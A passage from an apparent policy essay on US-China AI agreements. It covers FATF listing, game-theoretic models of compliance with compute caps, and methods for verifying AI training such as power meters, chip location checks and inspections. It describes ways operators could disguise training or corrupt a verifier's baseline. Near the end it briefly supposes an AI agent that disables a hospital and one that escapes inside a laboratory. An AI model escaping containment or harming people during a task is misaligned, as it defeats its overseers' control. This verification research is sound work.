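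The effect on crime is less certain than the effect on legislation. Morse reports that terrorist attacks decline after a country adopts a comprehensive law, but warns that a worried government may be taking other measures at the same time. Turkey came off the grey list in June 2024 after three years, although critics still accused it of helping Hamas. The Washington Examiner's *Turkey delisting exposes financial watchdog’s blind spot* (2024) presents this as proof that a country can satisfy the FATF on paper without disrupting terrorist financing. The evaluation round that began in late 2025 gives more weight to results, which are harder for a country to produce than a new statute.

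Listing by the FATF also harms innocent people. According to Just Security, it often leads the World Bank and commercial banks to treat a whole country as high-risk and to slow or stop payments there. The FATF has listed 87 countries over the years. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts only three countries from the Global North on the list in 2025.

### Russia's suspension and countries too large to list

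In February 2023 the FATF put South Africa and Nigeria on its grey list, according to Politicsweb's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 22-24 February 2023* (2023). At the same meeting it suspended Russia's membership over the invasion of Ukraine, the first time it had suspended a member. Russia could no longer take part in the FATF's decisions but still had to follow the standards and pay its dues, and it stayed in the regional group for Eurasia.

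Suspension did not warn banks about the risk of handling Russian money, as blacklisting would have. Ukraine asked for Russia to be blacklisted at several meetings in 2023 and 2024, but members did not agree. There was a technical case against it, because Russia had received fairly good grades in 2019. There was also a commercial case, because Indian and Chinese companies were buying large amounts of Russian oil and blacklisting would have made Indian and Chinese banks' business with Russia riskier. Western sanctions had already cut off many Russian banks, so blacklisting would have had the most effect in the countries least willing to support it.

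Being an American ally does not keep a country off the FATF's list, which has included Greece, Turkey and the Philippines, all treaty allies of the United States. A large economy offers more protection. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible grade for its efforts to find out who really owns companies, but it did well enough on other measures to avoid being listed. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. Even if the FATF listed the United States, few banks could respond by avoiding dollars. Panama, by contrast, knows that a bank can stop dealing with it and lose little business.

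### Could AI chips or model releases work as a gate?

The NSG and the FATF both benefit from checkpoints that transactions must pass, where somebody already has the power and a reason to refuse them. AI has a few possible checkpoints, some better than others.

| What passes through | Who can refuse | Main ways round |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear equipment | Licensing officers in supplier countries | False final users; a government that wants the sale |
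| International payments | Banks | Cash, cryptocurrency, less careful banks |
| Advanced AI chips | Licensing officers in the few countries that make them | Smuggling, renting chips abroad, Chinese chips |
| Use of a model on its developer's computers | The developer | False identities, a competitor's model |
| A downloadable open-weight model | The developer, but only before release | Anyone can copy it afterwards |

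Chips look most like nuclear equipment, because few companies can make the most advanced ones and the United States already requires licences for many exports. But American chip controls are aimed at China, whereas Washington and Moscow joined the NSG as suppliers that both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. Shared chip controls would need a buyer that the United States and China both feared, such as a criminal group assembling computing power for cyberattacks. Each country could then put the same conditions into its own export law and notify the other of refusals, so that a buyer refused by Nvidia could not buy from Huawei instead.

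Controlling how buyers use AI chips after the sale would be much harder. The IAEA can inspect a reactor and measure its fuel, but no agency has the right to check what a foreign data centre is computing, and the same chips can train a weather model or a hacking agent. Without such checks, a licence can keep chips from a known suspect but gives little assurance about how an approved customer uses them.

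A developer that keeps its model on its own computers is more like a bank. It can check who its customers are and refuse suspicious ones, as Anthropic did when it restricted access to Mythos. Governments could require such checks and share the names of people whom developers had refused, though companies would want to keep their customers' identities from competitors. The developer of an open-weight model can refuse access only before releasing it. Since many leading Chinese models are open-weight, access controls would restrict American companies far more than Chinese ones unless Beijing also controlled releases.

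Governments could also copy the FATF more directly, by evaluating how well each country supervises AI and publishing a list of the worst. Cloud companies, insurers and corporate customers might then demand more checks before doing business in the listed countries. This could pressure a country such as Malaysia, which has attracted large data centres and depends on foreign customers to fill them. It would have little effect on the United States or China, because most of those customers want to buy their models and chips.

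## Why a promise without a court holds or fails

The United States and China are too large for other countries' banks and licensing officers to discipline, and no court is likely to hear a dispute between them over AI. If either breaks a promise, the other has to punish it. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, describe three ways a breach can hurt the state that commits it: other governments may trust it less, retaliate, or stop keeping their own side of the bargain.

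The threat to stop complying works even without a treaty in force. In 1979 President Carter signed SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, but he gave up on ratifying it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Reagan administration told Moscow in 1982 that it would not seek ratification either, but Reagan said the United States would respect the limits as long as the Soviet Union did. Both governments applied them for several years. In 1986 Reagan, who accused Moscow of violations, let American forces exceed the limits.

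### The repeated game

Suppose Washington and Beijing agree to limit the computing power that their companies use to train AI models. Each year, each government either keeps the limit or secretly exceeds it. What it gains that year depends on what both of them do:

- T, if it races while the other restrains itself;
- R, if both restrain themselves;
- P, if both race.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P, so this is a collaboration problem. Whether the promise holds also depends on q, the chance that the other side detects cheating in a given year, and d, the weight a government gives to next year compared with this year. At d = 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90% as much as the same benefit now. If either side detects cheating, both race permanently from the following year.

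A government that cheats for one year gains T − R at once. With probability q the other side catches it, and it then receives P instead of R in every later year. That loss counts for d next year, d² the year after and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d). Restraint is therefore worthwhile if

T − R ≤ q(R − P) × d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and moving the terms that contain d to the right gives

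T − R ≤ d[(T − R) + q(R − P)],

and dividing by the bracket gives the threshold:

d ≥ (T − R) / [(T − R) + q(R − P)].

A plan to cheat every year until caught leads to the same threshold, because the government faces the same choice again each year.

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, and certain detection, restraint holds if d is at least 0.5. If the chance of detection is only 25%, d has to be at least 0.8. A government with d = 0.9 would then comply, because cheating would bring a gain of 2 and an expected loss of 4.5. At d = 0.7 the expected loss is only about 1.2, so it would cheat. If the prize for racing alone rises to T = 9, with detection still at 25%, the threshold rises to about 0.92. The payoff units are arbitrary, and only the size of the temptation relative to the value of cooperation affects the result.

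Even with a court, cheating would still have to be detected. Guzman and Meyer argue that making a promise legally binding increases the harm a state suffers for breaking it. But the state suffers that harm only if it is caught. If a court could impose a penalty worth 4, and the chance of detection were 25%, a government deciding whether to cheat would expect a penalty of at most 1. Legal penalties also have a drawback for both parties, since retaliation hurts the state that retaliates, and the victim gains nothing from the damage to the cheating state's reputation. Governments that expect some breaches may therefore prefer a less binding promise.

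Detection also deters only if the victim acts on it. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to respond seriously to violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If the United States detected half of all violations but acted on only half of those, a cheat would face an effective q of 25%.

### A pledge that may not last

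A pledge can also end even if nobody cheats. A new president may drop it, or a crisis over Taiwan may end all cooperation. Suppose it has an 80% chance of surviving each year, whatever the two governments do under it. Future restraint then matters less to each government because the pledge may end anyway, and the threshold applies to 0.8 × d rather than d. A patient government with d = 0.95 behaves as if its d were 0.76. That is below the threshold of 0.8 for T = 5 and 25% detection, so it cheats on a pledge it would have kept if the pledge had been secure.

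In this example, raising the pledge's chance of survival to about 85%, or the chance of detection to about 32%, would be enough to restore restraint. Support from both main parties in Washington could raise the chance of survival that far, and better monitoring could do the same for detection. The 80% figure is illustrative, but it is not unreasonably low, because it gives the pledge about an even chance of lasting three years, whereas the official AI talks of 2024 ended after a single round.

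In a 2026 book on arms control between adversaries, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can also help governments reach agreements. States that used to rely on informal understandings may hedge by signing agreements with light monitoring, while states that expected deception may risk an agreement with intensive verification. A new leader could therefore make it easier to sign a new pledge, even while making existing pledges less reliable.

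### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that nobody is ever falsely accused. Suppose instead that an honest government has a 5% chance each year of setting off an alarm that ends cooperation, while a cheat still has a 25% chance. Honesty now lowers the yearly chance of an alarm by 20 percentage points instead of 25, and cooperation between honest governments no longer lasts indefinitely. With T = 5, the threshold rises from 0.8 to about 0.87. A milder punishment, such as suspending cooperation for one year, would reduce the harm from false alarms. But with these payoffs a one-year suspension would never deter cheating, even if detection were certain, because the loss of 2 comes a year later than the gain of 2.

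The country that is behind may also fear that mutual restraint would keep it behind. If R were worth only 2 to China, with T and P unchanged and 25% detection, China's threshold would be about 0.92, while America's would stay at 0.8. The pledge would hold only as long as the less satisfied government had reason to keep it. Chip licences or other benefits could make restraint more attractive to China, although they might also help it race if the deal collapsed.

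Treating a government as a single actor is a simplification because of domestic politics. A president near the end of a term may enjoy the gains from racing and leave the consequences to a successor. A company may exceed the limit without telling its own government. Officials who have staked their careers on the agreement may hesitate to report a violation by the other side.

The most serious omission is a permanent lead. If a year of secret racing produced systems so powerful that the other country could never catch up, that country would have no later round in which to punish the cheat. In the formula, T would grow and the threshold would approach 1. The victim's loss does not appear in the threshold, because a government planning to cheat expects the other to comply, but fear of that loss could stop either government from signing.

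Nobody knows whether AI can give a country a decisive lead. Chinese developers have so far stayed only months behind American ones, partly by learning from their models, which suggests that leads are hard to keep. But a secret programme would reveal less to copy, and automated AI research could widen a gap faster than past experience suggests. An agreement may fail if even one government believes a decisive lead is possible.

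### High compliance and shallow promises

Governments keep most of their international promises, and some scholars concluded in the 1990s that enforcement mattered little. They attributed most breaches to problems that better management could solve, such as unclear rules or weak administration. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that governments have generally complied with little enforcement. They reject the conclusion because governments choose which promises to make, and often choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway.

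Even if governments have kept every easy promise, that is little evidence of how they would treat hard ones. Similarly, a bank that lends only to rich customers will have few defaults, but this does not show that it could safely lend to everybody without checking their income.

The game shows why deeper promises need more enforcement. When a government has no wish to do what it promises not to do, T is no larger than R, and it complies even if nobody is watching. A government with d = 0.85 would also keep the promise if T were 5 and the chance of detection were 25%. If the two sides then agreed on a deeper limit that raised T to 9, the same government would cheat unless the chance of detection rose to about 53%, and nothing in its earlier record would have revealed this.

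The argument does not prove that every well-kept agreement is shallow, because parties would also always keep a promise that required real sacrifice if detection and punishment were strong enough.

### Transparency and security

Although detection matters so much, rivals seldom give each other's inspectors full access. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why, using a model in which one state can arm and another watches it. The watching state offers concessions in return for restraint and withdraws them if it finds cheating. The arming state complies if the concessions it expects to lose by cheating are worth at least as much as its gain from new weapons minus the cost of building them. A state that can arm quickly, or gain a great deal by arming, needs closer watching.

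Inspections can reveal cheating, but they may also reveal where to attack a base or how weak its defences are. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the arming state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always make a deal, however great the temptation. Perfect monitoring would detect cheating immediately, so the cheat would be no better off than if it had armed openly without an agreement. In the repeated game, by contrast, a cheat always gets T for a full year before any punishment. Faster detection would reduce that gain and make punishment more likely. Monthly checks on a data centre could therefore be much more valuable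 than an annual report of the same quality.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three periods of rivalry:

- **Iraq, 1990 to 2003.** Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but obstructed inspectors because Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. The inspections could not prove that Iraq had disarmed for good, which contributed to the 2003 war.
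- **The great powers between the world wars.** France wanted inspections to verify limits on German arms, while Britain feared that they would expose its own military weaknesses. Limits on large warships succeeded because spies could count the ships.
- **The Cold War.** Most agreements covered weapons that each side could count without help. Inspections became acceptable only in the rare cases where the governments thought they would reveal little else.

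These rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of it. There were other obstacles, including Saddam's plan to resume his programmes once sanctions ended. Like the repeated game, the model leaves out false alarms, and including them would make intrusive monitoring less attractive.

The trade-off is severe for AI. An inspector who can see enough of a training run to confirm its purpose may also learn how to repeat it, and a copied model is far easier to carry away than a missile. The same data centre may serve a hospital, an online shop and an army. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines how this mix of civilian and military uses complicates arms control. Governments want to restrict the military use without giving up the civilian one, so they must tell the two apart. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster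 I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) argues that this problem is worse for computing power than for nuclear material or DNA synthesis machines.

Equipment that reports very little could ease the trade-off. Both governments would examine a sealed device before installing it, and it would then report only whether the work in a data centre matched what the operator had declared. Most technical research on AI verification is an attempt to build such a device.

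### What AI rivals could check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks, confirming that declared computing complies with the rules and confirming that nobody is doing undeclared computing elsewhere. They interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely independent ways of gathering evidence, using features in the chips, devices attached to them, and people. The methods that rely on people are closest to ready. Most of the technical methods need much more engineering work, and until that is done, determined states could probably evade them.

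*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical and administrative methods and similarly concludes that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, are the least mature. The table combines these assessments with recent tests.

| Method | What it could show | Maturity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Who owns the chips | Usable now | Smuggling and missing records |
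| Satellite images | Large data centres | Usable now | Small or disguised sites |
| Chip location checks | Whether a registered chip is where its owner says | Near-term | Chips outside the register |
| Power meter for a whole data centre | Whether a known site is training a model | Coarse readings now; detection of training tested only in simulation | Other work with a similar rhythm |
| Current sensor on one chip | Whether the chip is doing undeclared work | Laboratory test | An operator can corrupt the comparison data |
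| Meter inside the chip | How much computing the chip has done | Needs years of development | Each side must trust the chip's maker |
| On-site inspection | What equipment is present and how staff use it | Usable now, with the host's consent | Exposes secrets and needs many people |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites, false declarations, unreported incidents | Simple to set up | Depends on whether staff will talk |
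| Incident reports | Accidents that a government admits | Some national rules; US-China procedure unfinished | Silence about accidents with no outside victim |

Advanced chips are easier to count because very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming the owners. The paper estimates that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further work. Intelligence agencies may know more, but even 1% of those chips, about 10,000, would make a large cluster.

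A register of owners does not reveal where the chips are. Epoch AI had located data centres containing only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large, visible sites. Under one proposed check, servers in known places would send each chip a coded question and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Ansari considers a software version feasible soon, and reports an estimate that setting it up and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million.

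**Finding data centres.** Large sites are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site with 1,000 chips can have the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source study, so spy agencies can probably do better. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, the researchers cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

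Some proposed hiding places may prove impractical. For example, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody has established whether underwater data centres could be large enough to train frontier models.

AI training at a known datacentre produces a regular pattern in power use, because the chips calculate together and then use less power while they exchange results, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this pattern. On simulated data, the meter detected at least 96% of unconcealed training, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Operators could hide training by varying the amount of work in each step. The best disguise concealed up to 73% of five-minute samples, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the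 disguised runs.

In small-scale experiments, that disguise also required the operator to use 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. Monitoring could thus discourage cheating by reducing T, even when it failed to detect the cheating. Nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre with many chips, and other loads with a similar cycle would also trigger it.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of electric current from only one chip, which was running a small model. A program learned from these recordings what permitted work looked like and flagged anything different. It detected all 188 episodes in which Kimpson had inserted training between permitted tasks, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips monitored separately would produce more than 1,000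 false alarms an hour, although a single alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate.

The test also exposed a way to cheat. The verifier needs a recording of honest work for comparison, but the operator could secretly train a model while the verifier makes it. When the data used to set the alarm level included about ninety seconds of training, one kind of later cheating was completely hidden, and the program gave no warning that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore need to control the chips while making the recording.

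Meters inside the chips would give a more direct count, but Ansari reports an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. Chinese officials would also have to trust meters in American-designed chips, or Americans would have to trust meters in Huawei's.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often replace technology that does not exist yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, takes this furthest. If inspectors could not establish what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This would work with existing equipment and reveal little about the owner's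 models. But valuable computers would sit idle because inspectors had doubts, and few governments would accept that unless they were very frightened of AI.

Inspectors can visit only the places they know about. Whistleblowers and interviews could help find hidden sites, since large data centres need builders, electricians and engineers. But a government can select loyal staff and punish those who talk, and China could silence an employee more easily than the United States could. Nobody knows how often whistleblowers and interviews would uncover a state-run violation.

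### How checkable are four promises?

The two governments have made the first three promises below in some form. A cap on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is only a proposal. The ratings are judgements based on the methods above.

| Promise | Evidence available to the other side | Temptation to cheat | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans control the use of nuclear weapons | Published doctrine and spying | Usually small | Very low |
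| Humans are involved in major military action | Little, even after an operation | Growing as war becomes faster | Very low |
| Each side gives notice of serious AI incidents | Damage at home, leaks, later admissions | Small for minor accidents, larger for embarrassing ones | Medium if the damage crosses the border, low otherwise |
| Neither side trains models above a compute cap | Chip records, satellites, meters and inspectors | Large | Fairly high at declared sites, low at hidden ones |

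Verifying a promise that only humans can order a nuclear launch would mean inspecting a country's most secret systems, and technicians could change the software after the inspectors left. The promise may still hold because few leaders want to give the decision to a machine. But in the 1980s the Soviet Union feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders, so it built a partly automatic system to ensure retaliation. It kept a human crew in that system, but a similar fear could tempt a future government to remove the crew.

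**Major military action.** As with autonomous drones, the wreckage would not show whether a person or a program made the decision. An investigator with full access to the records would still have to decide whether an officer who approved a machine's plan in two seconds was really involved. The governments also have not defined a "major" operation. This promise is more tempting to break than the nuclear one because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not.

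**Incident notice.** When an incident causes harm, the country harmed can discover that it wasn't warned. In the earlier example of an American agent that disables a Chengdu hospital, Chinese investigators would have the damaged computers and might eventually trace the attack, so Washington would have to consider that its silence could be discovered. Beijing would have no such evidence about an agent that escaped inside an American laboratory and harmed nobody. Such near misses might offer the most useful lessons, but a government could stay silent about them with little risk of being caught.

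The lower a compute cap is, the harder it is to check. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Suppose a hidden site had 10,000 H100s, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It would reach 10²⁴ operations in three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷. A site with only 1,000 chips, in a building that could pass for a supermarket, could still break the lowest cap within a month.

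A high cap is therefore much easier to verify, but would allow more dangerous models. Better training methods also reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so governments would have to lower the cap over time to prevent the same danger. Each reduction would make cheating easier to hide. A high cap might still give the two sides several years to build better monitoring.

Some experts want officials to start that work before any limit exists. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, examines how far the two countries could do this together. The two governments could begin by installing the same kind of power meter at one commercial data centre in each country. That would expose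 few secrets and show whether a method that works on simulated data also works in a real data centre.
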